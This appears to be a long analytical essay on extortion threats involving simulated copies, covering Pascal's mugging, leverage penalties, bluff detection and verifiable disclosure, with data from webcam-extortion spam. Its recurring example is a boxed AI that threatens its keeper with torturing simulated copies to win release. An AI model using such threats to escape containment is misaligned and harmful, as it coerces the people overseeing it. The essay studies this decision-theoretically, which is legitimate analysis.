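The square-root discount makes a claim of a million copies a thousand times less credible than a claim of one, but it still leaves odds of 20 to 1 that the target is a copy. Under that prior, a claim of 31 copies is enough to make the target give in.

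A commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that 3↑↑↑↑3 people would not fit into the part of the universe that anyone could ever affect, so the threat has zero probability if physics is as we think. But the same commenter thought it unreasonable to be certain of that, and a threatener can outweigh any fixed allowance for error by claiming enough copies. For example, if the target allows one chance in 10²⁴ that the threatener has unlimited computing power, a claim of 10²⁴ copies gives the target even odds of being a copy.

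### Hanson's 1/N prior

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment on the post that a world in which a great many people get hurt should correlate only weakly with what any random person claims he can bring about. Yudkowsky at first took this for an arbitrary penalty, but saw why it was justified when another commenter, Michael Vassar, remarked that it was easy to prove. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives. When one person decides the fate of N others, only one in N + 1 people is the decider. Somebody who knows nothing else about who he is should therefore put his chance of being the decider at about 1/N.

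In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty* and examines an objection to it. The stranger now offers to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) for five dollars. When you refuse, he tears open the sky. You still refuse, because your prior was one in a googolplex, and overcoming that would take about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than your eyes could ever deliver at about a million bits a second. By the same rule, a physicist would have to reject a simple theory that fits all the data if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, since people alive today could prevent that by blowing themselves up.

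Yudkowsky found a partial answer. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth, your credence rises from 1/N to a billion/N. That is still negligible, but multiplied by N lives it gives a billion expected lives, so you pay. N cancels out, and your response depends only on the strength of the evidence. He called this reasoning suspiciously clever, though he could not find a better prior.

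A target with a prior share of 0.02/N would respond to evidence in the same way. Its odds of being a copy start at 0.02, and evidence six times likelier from a genuine threatener than from a bluffer raises them to 0.12, just over the limit. This is reassuring for a target that uses the self-indication assumption, but odd for one that adds up the harm instead. If the threatener claimed a million copies, that target would give in even though it thought the odds were about eight million to one against the threat being genuine.

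Commenters found other problems with the penalty. One imagined a mugger who threatens a vast farm of pigs. Pigs never have to decide whether to pay a mugger, so counting the people who might be in the victim's position yields no penalty. Yudkowsky's later version counts every point in a chain of causes, whether or not it is a person. Another commenter noted that anyone who builds the penalty into their priors must accept the Doomsday Argument, by which our early place in human history is evidence that humanity won't last long. Yudkowsky added that a penalty of exactly 1/N is too weak. Each possible size of threat then contributes the same expected harm, and because there is no largest size, the total is infinite. He would therefore also penalize complicated hypotheses.

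Hanson's argument has a more basic problem when applied to copies. The stranger's victims have no say in what happens to them, whereas every simulated copy hears the threat and makes its own choice. If the threat is genuine, most hearers are copies, so Hanson's reasoning gives no grounds for doubting that one is a copy. It casts doubt only on being the original. The self-indication assumption removes even that doubt, because it multiplies the odds that the threat is genuine by N + 1, which exactly cancels the original's 1/(N + 1) share of the hearers in that case.

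If the prior share for copies falls as 1/N, the reason must be limits on what threateners can do. Running ten times as many copies takes about ten times as much computing. If each tenfold increase in computing power has a tenth as many owners, the share of threateners who could run N copies falls as 1/N. If it has a third as many owners, the share falls roughly as one over the square root of N, which is too slow to match 1/N. Nobody has figures for threateners, but their incentives favour the target, because a threatener that gains nothing by secretly running one copy also gains nothing by secretly running a million.

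### Other answers and their costs

Bostrom's Pascal says his utility function is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be for him. A target could instead set a limit. If it never counts the harm to copies as worse than 9 million, the harm to a million copies at 9 each, it can refuse any threat with a prior share below one in nine million, whatever N is. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that an AI might rewrite its own goals in a similar way. In its example, a stranger threatens a paperclip-making AI with the eradication of paperclips on a cosmic scale, and a credence of 10⁻¹² is enough to make the AI give in.

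There are independent reasons to want a ceiling on utility. A commenter cited a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that someone with unbounded utility, who thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible, will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But with a ceiling, victims beyond it count for nothing. When another commenter wrote that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3, Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for insensitivity to scale. A ceiling also does not protect a selfish target that uses the self-indication assumption. Such a target fears only its own suffering, which is 9 however many copies there are, and the number of copies, N, affects its credence instead.

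A simpler response is to ignore tiny probabilities, for example by treating anything below one in a billion as impossible. But the target has no obvious reason to draw the line there. It would also ignore each of a thousand independent risks just under the line, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is nearly one in a million.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) draws a more principled line with *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. The paper compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of saving astronomically many, and accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the value of everything else in the world. When that uncertainty is large, the tiny chance dominates only if its probability exceeds roughly one divided by the scale of the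 uncertainty. If the scale is a billion lives, an agent whose only obligation is to avoid dominated options may turn down a one-in-a-trillion chance, however large the payoff.

This would also help in cases where nobody is lying. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants a pint, and the argument for buying it is that everyday actions have a tiny but real chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

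For a target that counts observers, ignoring tiny probabilities helps only if the target ignores them before it counts. Suppose the prior probability that the copies exist is 10⁻¹² and the threatener claims 10¹⁵ of them. If the target first discards that possibility as too unlikely, it refuses. If it counts observers first, the odds that it is a copy are 1,000 to 1, so it can't dismiss the possibility as unlikely.

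A third answer treats an enormous N as a sign of bluffing. A truthful threatener can report only as many copies as its hardware will run, while a bluffer can pick any number. Yudkowsky warned against letting probabilities shrink just because the stakes are high. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and the number of people who would have died was no evidence that it couldn't. In a threat, the size of the number can be evidence, because a speaker with something to gain chose it.

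One commenter described how his belief in a threat would change with its size. A threat to kill one person unless he paid $5,000 would worry him, a threat to kill a thousand would worry him roughly a tenth as much, and he would ignore a threat to kill a million. He concluded that credibility falls faster than the threat grows. But by his figures, credibility falls only tenfold when the number of victims rises from one to a thousand, so the threat to kill a thousand still has the greater expected harm.

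The same thing can happen with copies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 threateners are genuine, and 19 of them run a thousand copies each while the other runs a million. The genuine threateners report their numbers truthfully. Of the 980 bluffers, half claim a thousand copies and half claim a million. Of the 509 claims to run a thousand copies, 19 are true, or 3.7%. Of the 491 claims to run a million, one is true, or 0.2%. The larger claim is about 18 times less likely to be true, so it is a sign of bluffing. But under the self-indication assumption, the odds that a target is a copy are about 37 to 1 if it hears "a thousand" and about 2,000 to 1 if it hears "a million".

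A target would refuse a claim of a million copies, at a harm of 9 and a cost of 1, only if bluffs outnumbered genuine threats by about nine million to one. So suspicion of large numbers protects the target only if genuine threats of that size are already rare enough to meet the earlier condition, N × *p*(N) < *c*/*h*. Bluffers could also avoid any number that would give them away.

### Threats that demand the opposite

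A reader of Armstrong's post about the boxed AI adapted the AI's threat so that any person could make it. He would imagine your life up to the moment you decide whether to give him $100, and if you refused, he would imagine you being tortured. He wouldn't need to get the details right, since the person he imagined would have nothing to compare them with.

Hardly anyone would pay to stop a stranger from imagining a million people suffering, because an imagined person almost certainly feels nothing and nobody can imagine a million people at once. Still, a target that gives in to one unsupported claim has the same reason to give in to every equally credible one. If a thousand strangers make such claims and the target pays each of them 1 unit, it loses 1,000 units.

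Strangers can also make incompatible demands. Dave's AI says it will hurt the copies that keep the box shut, and a rival says it will hurt the copies that open it. The standard reply to Pascal's original wager, in which belief in God is a bet on infinite reward, relies on the same kind of conflict. For every god who rewards belief, there might be another who rewards only atheists, and since all the rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel.

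Finite threats cancel only if they are nearly equal. Suppose each threatener claims a million copies, each has a prior share of one in a million, and Dave cares about every copy. Whatever he does, he expects to lose 9 through the threat he defies. The threats cancel, and he keeps the box shut because opening it would lose him 1 more. If the boxed AI is 20% more credible than its rival, he expects to lose 10.8 by keeping the box shut and 10 by opening it, so he should open it.

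If the AI and its rival each claim a million copies, their threats cancel as long as the AI is no more than about 11% more credible. If each claims a billion, that margin shrinks to about 0.01%. With numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3, any difference in credibility would keep the threats from cancelling.

Several commenters under Yudkowsky's post thought that the mugger's threat was cancelled by the opposite possibility, that he would kill those people only if he *did* get the five dollars. Others replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, so his threat is at least weak evidence that he would carry it out. *Pascal's Muggle* adds that even if the two possibilities had exactly equal prior probabilities, the mugger's words would not be exactly as likely under both.

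Exact cancellation is more plausible when nobody has made a claim. One commenter pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might conceivably save or destroy a vast number of lives, and that he had no evidence either way. Yudkowsky doubted that the two possibilities cancel exactly even in this case, because they are different programs and an AI that calculated their probabilities might not find them equal.

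Motives can also make one threat more believable than its opposite. The boxed AI wants to get out, so Dave can easily see why it would threaten him. He would find it harder to name somebody who wants the box shut and would torture simulated people to keep it that way. By contrast, threats attributed to AIs that nobody has built yet are close to symmetrical, because two future AIs that hated each other might punish opposite choices, and nobody knows which of them will exist.

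If the target's prior share doesn't fall with N, rivals can also outbid each other just by claiming more copies. When the AI claims a million copies, its rival can claim ten million, and Dave should obey whichever spoke last. With a prior share of 0.02/N, neither can gain by raising its number. Each threat then has an expected harm of 0.18, which is less than Dave would lose by opening the box, so he can keep it shut without working out whether the threats cancel.

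### Rewards for refusing, and the race to make duplicates

A target can respond with a counter-threat or a counter-offer. Another reader of Armstrong's post proposed that Dave promise himself that, if he ever builds a superintelligent AI, he will have it use a good part of a galaxy's resources to simulate him facing this threat. Every copy that refuses would get a surprise party and then a blissful existence. The boxed AI has perhaps a cubic metre of hardware, so the rewarded copies should vastly outnumber the punished ones.

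Suppose the AI's threat has an expected harm of 9, as before. Dave plans to run a million copies and give each a reward worth 0.1, but he thinks the chance that he will ever do so is 1 in 10,000. The expected reward for refusing is then 0.0001 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 10, which outweighs the threat. But the AI can reply that it is running ten million copies. It can also say that it will run them later if it ever escapes some other way, in which case the size of its box doesn't limit the number of copies.

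Dave also has the same problem as Matolcsi's survivors, who promise to reward a simulated AI. Once he is safe, he gains nothing by keeping his promise. Moreover, the rewarded copies can come only from an original who refused, so a Dave who expects to give in has little reason to think he is one of them. The reader who proposed the scheme conceded that it fails for anyone who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness.

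Elga ends his paper with a version of this contest in which both sides use torture. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each having experiences that match his own and facing torture if it surrendered. With 300 such brains and one Dup, his credence in being one of his own brains is 300/302, or about 99%, so he should not surrender. But the Philosophy Defense Force could have made thousands of duplicates first. If it made 5,000, his credence in being one of these duplicates would be about 94%, and he should surrender. Dr. Evil, in turn, could have made millions of brains. Elga was uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

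A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the vats only because he remembers building them, and that if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he isn't in one. Elga answered that Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's past without trusting that he is Dr. Evil.

In Elga's race, both sides have to actually build their brains because the force never lies. If it might be lying, Dr. Evil has good evidence of his own 300 vats but only a letter as evidence of the force's duplicates. Suppose the letter claims a million duplicates and he gives that claim a credence of 0.02. If he updates only on the fact that somebody sent a letter, he has about a 2% chance of being one of the force's duplicates and a 98% chance of being one of his own brains, so he should hold out. Under the self-indication assumption, the claimed duplicates have a weight of 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000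 against 300 for the vats, so he should surrender. To offset that one claim in the letter, he would have to build about 20,000 real vats.

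## How better checking changes the rate of bluffing

A target that could check the letter would not need to build any vats. Let the *detection probability*, *d*, be the chance that a check exposes a bluff. For example, an inspector might visit the threatener's machines and sometimes notice that they are idle. To begin with, assume that the check never flags a genuine threat, so a flag proves a bluff, and a claim without a flag could be genuine or a bluff.

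Even a target that may be a copy can use a check like this. If a bluffer runs no copies, only the original hears the threat, and its check returns a real result. A copy sees whatever result the threatener writes into the simulation, and the threatener will show it a clean one to match what the original sees when the threat is genuine. A target that sees a flag can therefore conclude that it is the original and that the threat is a bluff. The exception is a threatener that enjoys the harm, which might show its copies a false flag so that they refuse.

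If a proportion *b* of the threateners without a genuine threat make the claim, the target's credence in a claim that the check has not flagged is

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × (1 − *d*))

The effect of a better check depends on how *b* changes in response, which depends on what a bluffer loses when caught. The examples keep the prior share of 0.02 and the compliance threshold of 0.1.

### If exposure costs the bluffer nothing

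A bluffer that loses nothing by being caught may as well try, so all 1,000 possible threateners claim to run simulations, 20 of them truthfully. A check with a detection probability *d* of 0.5 exposes 490 of the 980 bluffs. Of the 510 claims left, 20, or 3.9%, are genuine, so the target should still refuse. For its credence to reach 0.1, the level at which it should obey, the check has to expose at least 800 of the bluffs, which takes a *d* of about 0.82. If *d* is higher than that, the target should obey every claim that the check hasn't flagged.

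The threateners do better as a result. When *d* is just below 0.82, none of them succeeds. Just above it, 200 do, and 180 of those are bluffing. A target that can't check any threats ignores them all, but one with a fairly good check gives in to every threat that passes, including the bluffs the check misses. If *d* rises to 0.9, 118 threateners succeed, and with a perfect check only the 20 genuine ones do.

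The target's loss can be counted in the same units as the compliance threshold, with 1 for each bluff it obeys and 9 for each genuine threat it defies. With no check, it refuses everyone and loses 20 × 9 = 180. When *d* is 0.82, it obeys 180 bluffs and still loses 180, so a check that catches four bluffs in five doesn't reduce its loss. The loss falls only when *d* is higher than 0.82, and it is 98 when *d* is 0.9.

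### If the threatener can commit to a bluff rate

Without any check, a threatener that could bind itself to bluff just under 18% of the time would be believed every time. With a check, it can afford to bluff more. What matters to the target is the number of bluffs that get through, which has to stay at or below 180 in 1,000, so the threatener can raise its bluff rate to

*b* = 0.18 / (1 − *d*)

At a *d* of 0.5, the bluff rate is 0.37. The threateners make 360 false claims and the check exposes 180, leaving 180 alongside the 20 true ones, as before. 200 threateners still get their way, and the target's loss is still 180. At a *d* of about 0.82, the bluff rate reaches 1 and cannot rise further, so better checking beyond that point helps the target.

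*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) shows that occasional fact-checking can lead a sender to lie more often. In the model, the sender first commits to a rule for how often it will lie in each of two possible states of the world, and the receiver knows the rule. The sender then learns the state and sends a message naming one of the two. If the message is false, the receiver has a fixed probability of learning that it is a lie. The receiver then chooses between two actions. The sender wants the same action in both states, while the receiver wants it only if its credence in the favourable state is at least *t*. The paper's example is a politician who always wants war, addressing voters who want it only when it is justified. Occasional fact-checking makes voters trust any pro-war statement that survives it more than they need to in order to support war, so the politician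 lies more often.

If *μ* is the initial probability of the favourable state, the sender can cancel out the check completely as long as the detection probability is no higher than

1 − *μ*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *μ*))

Substituting the prior share for *μ* and the compliance threshold for *t* gives 1 − 0.018/0.098, or about 0.816. The subtracted fraction is the bluff rate without a check, so the rarer genuine threats are, the better a check has to be before it helps anyone. With a prior share of 0.001, it would have to catch 99.1% of bluffs. For an AI whose software the threatener has copied, with a prior share of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2, about 56% would be enough. Min and Ederer observe that a receiver who had to pay for a better detector would only want one that catches more than this minimum.

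Their detector also catches false denials, so when detection is good enough, a sender sometimes lies against its apparent interest. With the figures used here and a *d* of 0.9, a threatener that really is running copies would deny it 46% of the time. The check exposes nine in ten of these denials, which proves that the copies are real, and the target gives in. When a denial passes the check, the target is still just willing to comply, because threateners without copies hardly ever admit to having none. By mixing its messages, the threatener gets compliance about 125 times in 1,000, compared with 118 if it always claimed to be running copies.

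Few extortionists can bind themselves to a bluff rate. Min and Ederer therefore let the commitment hold only some of the time, and otherwise the threatener says whatever suits it. When both the commitment and the check are weak, no claim the threatener makes is believable, so its best course is to deny having copies when it has them and hope the check exposes the lie. A better check helps the target here, because each exposed denial reveals that the copies exist. But if the commitment holds 30% of the time, an unflagged claim becomes just credible enough for the target to comply once *d* passes about 0.74, and the threatener switches from denying copies to claiming them. The target's expected loss then jumps from about 47 to 180, so it would have been better off with the slightly worse check.

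A threatener could also avoid the check by saying nothing false. Min and Ederer consider senders who may use vague messages, such as "the state is either zero or one". No check can flag that message, because it is always true. A threatener could say "I may or may not be running copies of you" whenever it has copies and 18% of the time when it has none, and otherwise admit that it has none. It would then do as well as it could with no check. The check also makes no difference if there are three or more possible states, such as no copies, a thousand or a million. A receiver who catches a lie then learns only that the state is not the one the sender named.

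Checking the threatener's machines would help the target more than checking what the threatener says. If the inspector finds out the truth half the time, regardless of the threatener's message, that message matters only in the other half of cases. The threatener then goes back to bluffing 18% of the time, and the target's loss falls by half, to 90.

### If exposure costs the bluffer something

Dave might wipe the boxed AI if he caught it lying. A human extortionist might go to prison or lose the chance to threaten anyone else. Let *L* be what an exposed bluffer loses, and let *x* now be the chance that the target obeys a claim that has passed the check. A bluff then yields on average

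(1 − *d*) × *xG* − *d* × *L*

Even if the target obeys every unflagged claim, bluffing stops once *d*, the chance that the check catches a bluff, exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the prize and *L* is the penalty. Above that threshold, the expected payoff from bluffing is negative. With a prize of 100, the check has to catch more than one bluff in four if the penalty is 300, and more than one in ten if it is 900.

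Below that point the two sides settle into the same kind of balance as when lying costs a little. Setting the bluffers' expected gain to zero gives

*x* = *dL* / ((1 − *d*)*G*)

which rises with *d*. The bluff rate is again 0.18/(1 − *d*), so it rises as well. Here are the three cases side by side, with a prize of 100 and a penalty of 300 in the last two columns:

| *d* | Credence in an unflagged claim if everyone claims | Bluff rate with full commitment | Bluff rate when exposure costs 300 | Chance that the target obeys an unflagged claim when exposure costs 300 |
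|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.093 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |

As the check improves, the bluff rate climbs from 0.18 to nearly 0.25 before bluffing stops altogether, so somebody who saw only the climb might conclude that checking was useless or even harmful. At a *d* of 0.2, 150 of the 1,000 threateners get their way, but once *d* passes 0.25, only the 20 genuine ones do. Those 20 now succeed every time, whereas without the check they were always refused.

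A larger penalty has a similar effect when *d* stays fixed. At a *d* of 0.2, the share of all threateners that succeed rises from zero to 20% as the penalty approaches 400, then drops to 2%. Hodler, Loertscher and Rohner (2014), in *Persuasion, binary choice, and the costs of dishonesty*, find the same general shape for an expert advising a decision maker with two options. As the cost of dishonesty grows, the expert's chance of persuading first rises and then falls. It rises because a small cost makes the expert more credible while they are still willing to lie, and it falls because a large cost keeps them honest.

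In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a bigger lie harms the liar more, and each further exaggeration adds more harm than the last. A penalty for exposure need not grow this way. If exposed bluffers are wiped, the penalty is the same for claiming a billion copies as for claiming ten, so it limits how many threateners bluff but not how large their threats are.

### Detectors that also raise false alarms

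A real inspector would sometimes accuse an honest threatener. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study a detector that sometimes flags true statements but is more likely to flag lies. They apply it to computer security, where a network's defender can make a decoy machine, called a honeypot, look busy with ordinary work, or make a real machine look idle. An attacker has to guess which machines are real, using software that sometimes spots the disguise.

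They call a detector *aggressive* if the share of lies it catches is larger than the share of true statements it lets pass, and *conservative* if it is smaller. They prove that when the receiver's two kinds of mistake matter equally and the game has a single equilibrium, aggressive detectors lead the sender to tell the truth at least half the time, and conservative ones lead it to lie at least half the time. For example, if a detector flags 90% of lies and 30% of true statements, and the sender is equally likely to be of either type, their formulas imply that the sender is honest 87.5% of the time. If the detector instead flags 70% of lies and 10% of true statements, the sender is honest 12.5% of the time.

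The extra honesty doesn't help the receiver. The receiver guesses right 75% of the time with either detector, because a receiver who knows that most messages are false can allow for that. With a detector whose errors are balanced, flagging 80% of lies and 20% of true statements, the receiver guesses right 80% of the time. This fits numerical experiments by Pawlick and colleagues, in which receivers did best with equal error rates.

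The result also depends on the network's defender wanting the attacker to guess wrong in both states, which means a false alarm helps the defender. With an aggressive detector, the defender can tell the truth and hope that a false alarm makes the attacker disbelieve it. A threatener never wants the target to disbelieve a true claim, so a false alarm can only hurt the threatener. Tuning a detector to catch more lies therefore can't be relied on to make threateners more honest in the same way.

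Min and Ederer extend their model to false alarms, and in that version the sender does always want the same action. If the check wrongly flags 5% of genuine threats, 19 of the 20 pass. The threateners can then let only 171 bluffs through, so 190 threats succeed instead of 200. At a *d* of 0.5, the committed bluff rate falls from 0.37 to 0.35. The target's loss stays at 180, with 171 from obeying bluffs and 9 from defying one genuine threat, so rare false alarms hurt the threatener without helping the target.

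### Why weak detection can make other liars honest

A more hopeful result is that even a weak check can make precise reports possible. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) gives the receiver a lie detector in a game like the one between Sally and Rayco, in which Sally wants a job 0.1 more demanding than her ability warrants. Without a detector, she can report her ability only roughly. By a formula in Balbuzanov's proof, a detector that catches between about 4% and 98% of lies lets her report it exactly.

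It works because Rayco can respond to a detected lie with the most unsuitable job available. If Rayco catches Sally falsely claiming 0.5 or more, it gives her the least demanding job, and if it catches her falsely claiming less than 0.5, it gives her the most demanding one. Sally's loss is the square of the gap between the job she gets and the one she wants. If she is honest, the gap is 0.1 and her loss is 0.1², or 0.01. If the detector catches one lie in twenty, her most tempting lie has an average loss of at least 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5², or about 0.012, so she does slightly better by telling the truth.

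The detector can't be arbitrarily weak, and the weakest one that works depends on how far Sally's wishes diverge from Rayco's. If she wanted the demands to be 0.2 higher than her ability, it would have to catch at least 20% of lies. If she wanted them more than 0.25 higher, no detector short of a perfect one would make her fully honest. A very good but imperfect detector also fails, for a less obvious reason. When Rayco catches nearly every lie, Sally can choose a lie in order to be caught, and so pick the job that Rayco gives to people who tell it. (Allowing her to be vague solves this problem. Balbuzanov finds that full honesty is then possible for all sufficiently high detection probabilities.)

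None of this applies to a threatener, because Rayco's punishment depends on Sally wanting to avoid both extremes. She and Rayco disagree by 0.1, but they agree that an able person shouldn't have a trivial job and that a less able one shouldn't have an impossible one. A threatener without copies has nothing similar to fear. If the target catches the bluff, the worst it can do is refuse, which it would also do if the threatener admitted the truth. If every other threatener were honest, the target would believe any unflagged claim, and a bluffer would gain (1 − *d*) × *G* on average, which is positive unless the check is perfect. Min and Ederer make the same comparison and conclude that full honesty is never an equilibrium when the two sides have no common interest. Only a penalty like *L*, which comes from outside the conversation, can deter a bluffer.

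An exaggerator is easier to deter than an outright bluffer. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, study a sender who always wants the receiver to do as much as possible, and a receiver who must pay to inspect each claim. When every level of the truth is equally likely, senders fall into three groups in the receiver's best equilibrium. Those with the most to boast about make precise, true claims, and those with the least lie by making the same claims. Those in the middle make a vague, true claim, because a sender caught lying is assumed to be among those with the least. The receiver inspects the precise claims at random and never inspects the vague one.

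The middle group could be threateners that run a thousand copies and are tempted to claim a million. If the target would offer a partial concession to a vague threat, a threatener caught exaggerating would lose that concession, because the target would assume it was running no copies at all. Threateners that really run none are in the bottom group, which bluffs.

In this equilibrium, what the receiver learns from inspecting is worth only as much as the resources it spends to inspect, so it benefits only because inspection deters lies. If the receiver expected only the truth, it would stop inspecting, and claims would then carry no information. A target therefore could not eliminate bluffing by checking only when checking seems worthwhile, because checking seems worthwhile only while some threateners are bluffing.

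Cheaper inspection may not help either. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), a sender chooses how much to reveal publicly, and receivers then decide whether to pay for an inspection. When inspection gets cheaper, the sender sometimes reveals less. Receivers then inspect more often, but their decisions get so much worse that they lose overall, and in some cases the sender loses too. Receivers also have less reason to inspect if they expect to hear about someone else's inspection. If the boxed AI threatened a hundred keepers at once, each might leave the checking to the others.

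### Proof that the threatener volunteers

If a threatener really is running simulations and can open its machines to the target, it has every reason to do so without waiting for an inspection. A bluffer can't do the same. Economists call this *verifiable disclosure*, meaning that the sender may stay silent but anything it reveals must be true.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers in 1981, that silence can then reveal nearly everything. Suppose Sally has a test certificate that she can show or hide but not forge, with a score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely. If everybody hid the certificate, Rayco would expect a score of 60, so anyone with 80 or 100 would show it. The average among those still hiding it would then be 40, so someone with 60 would show it too. That would lower the average to 30, so someone with 40 would also show it. Only a score of 20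 would stay hidden, and Rayco could infer that score from a hidden certificate. This process is called *unravelling*. Balbuzanov notes that later work extended the result to a wide class of games, including those with preferences like Sally's.

If unravelling applied to the threat, every genuine threatener would prove its claim, so the target could treat any claim without proof as a bluff. But Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that unravelling stops if the sender may have nothing to show. Because some people never took the test, someone with a low score can pretend to be one of them. Likewise, a bluffer can say that its copies are real but that it has no way to prove it.

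That excuse is weak when most genuine threateners have proof. If 90% of them can prove their claim and do so, only 2 of the 20 make it without proof. If the other 980 threateners all make the same claim falsely, the target's credence in an unproved claim is 2/982, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% if nobody could prove anything. If lying carries a small penalty, most bluffers drop out, as before, leaving about 18. Nine in ten unproved claims are then false, just as when nobody had proof.

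Proof can protect a target from the most extreme threats. When the threatened harm was 99 times the loss from giving in, universal bluffing worked because the prior share of genuine threateners was above the threshold of 0.01. But once just over half of the genuine threateners can prove their claims, the target's credence in an unproved claim falls below that threshold, so the target can refuse it and bluffers gain nothing.

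Proof need not reveal everything, because the target only chooses between giving in and refusing. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that when the receiver has a limited number of possible actions, the sender may not fully reveal the truth in every equilibrium. Suppose a target adds up the harm to all the copies, expects each copy to suffer a harm of 1, and would lose 99 by giving in. Half of the threateners run 50 copies and half run 150. If each proves only that it runs *at least* 50, the target expects an average of 100 copies and gives in to both. The threatener with 150 copies has no reason to prove the full number, because the target already gives in. The one with 50 also gets compliance, although the target would refuse if it knew the number.

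### Proof as a reason to run the copies

All of this has held the number of genuine threats fixed. The earlier estimate of 20 in 1,000 depended on the original being unable to see the copies. Proof removes that condition. If the target obeys a proved claim, a threatener that can prove it gets

*G* − *s*

by running the copies, where *s* is again the cost of running them, and nothing by bluffing to a target that ignores unproved claims. It should run them whenever *G* exceeds *s*. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, it gains 95, and it doesn't even have to pay for the punishment, because the target has given in.

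In the earlier estimate, 200 of the 1,000 possible threateners could make the copies, but only 40 did, and no threats succeeded. If all 200 could prove everything they claimed, they would all run the copies, and there would be 200 successful threats, all of them genuine.

Whether the target is worse off depends on whom it counts. For the 20 threateners who would have hurt their copies anyway, proof lets the target save those copies at the price of giving in. But 180 threateners had no genuine threat before. Without proof, they could only have bluffed, the target would have refused them, and nobody would have suffered anything. With proof, 180 originals each lose what they surrender. A target that could choose in advance what kind of world to live in, and cared mainly about what its original would lose, should prefer the one where nobody can prove such things. (It might also get some of that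 protection by refusing to look at proof.)

An imperfect check creates part of the same incentive when bluffers face a penalty. In the earlier case, the prize was 100 and the penalty was 300. Here, punishing the copies after each refusal also costs 10. If the check catches only one bluff in twenty, the target obeys about 16% of unflagged claims. A threatener with real copies then expects to gain 15.8 from the claim. It spends 5 on running the copies and about 8.4 on average on punishing them, which leaves about 2.4. Without the check, it would have lost 15. A modest check is therefore enough to make genuine threats profitable, and the prior share would not stay at 0.02. A low rate of bluffing would then partly reflect the simulations that the check had encouraged.

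### What a check can reach

The calculations so far treat a claim as a single thing to check, but it has three parts, and some are easier to check than others. An inspector can examine a threatener's hardware and power consumption. With access to the machines, an inspector might also establish that a particular program ran and what it produced. When the target is an AI, the inspector could confirm that the running program is identical to the target's own software.

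A human target has no such file to compare, and the inspector still could not tell whether the program feels anything or what the threatener will do with it after Dave refuses. A check could show what will happen to the copies only if the threatener had handed them over to a machine that it couldn't control and whose code the inspector could read.

A threatener may not need either kind of proof. Suppose an inspector confirms that a million programs resembling Dave are running. Let *w* be Dave's credence that they have experiences like his, and *f* the chance that the threatener would hurt those that refuse. If Dave updates only on the inspector's report, and doesn't weight his credence by the number of hearers, his credence in being a copy is practically *w*. His expected loss is then 1 − *w* if he gives in and *w* × *f* × 9 if he refuses. He should give in once *w* is above about 0.18 if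 *f* is 0.5, or above about 0.53 if *f* is 0.1.

An AI target has less reason to doubt that its copies can feel. If it feels anything, it would be strange for an identical program on the same kind of computer to feel nothing, so *w* is close to 1. Once it knows that a million copies of it are running, it is almost certainly one of them and has nothing real to surrender. It then loses almost nothing by giving in, so even a small chance that the threatener would follow through is enough to make it comply.

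## Bluffing measured in real extortion and in experiments

Nobody has recorded a real threat against simulated copies, so nobody can count how many such threats are bluffs. But criminals make other threats that are easy to make and that victims can't check. Some of these have left evidence, such as payments on the public Bitcoin ledger, files on servers that police seized, and deadlines that passed without an attack.

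### Emails that claim to have webcam footage

Since 2018, spammers have sent emails claiming that they infected the recipient's computer through a pornographic website and filmed the recipient with the computer's camera. They threaten to send the video to the recipient's contacts unless the recipient pays them in Bitcoin. In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) studied 4,340,736 of these emails, which a security company had intercepted before they reached anyone.

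Paquet-Clouston and colleagues treat the threat as false throughout. They did not examine anyone's computer, but the emails give good reasons to think the threat was false. Many quoted one of the recipient's passwords as proof of the hack. The researchers took a random quarter of the 632,688 passwords that appeared only once and found about 51% of them in 21 public data breaches, so for at least half of these emails the sender could have downloaded the proof without touching the recipient's computer. The senders also used only 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, about one for every 350 emails. A blackmailer who gives hundreds of people the same address can't tell which of them has paid, and so can't spare the ones who did.

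Only 245 of the addresses received money. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues added other addresses that the same people appeared to control and counted between 2,252 and 2,346 payments over 11 months. These payments totaled $1.30 to $1.35 million, or about $577 each.

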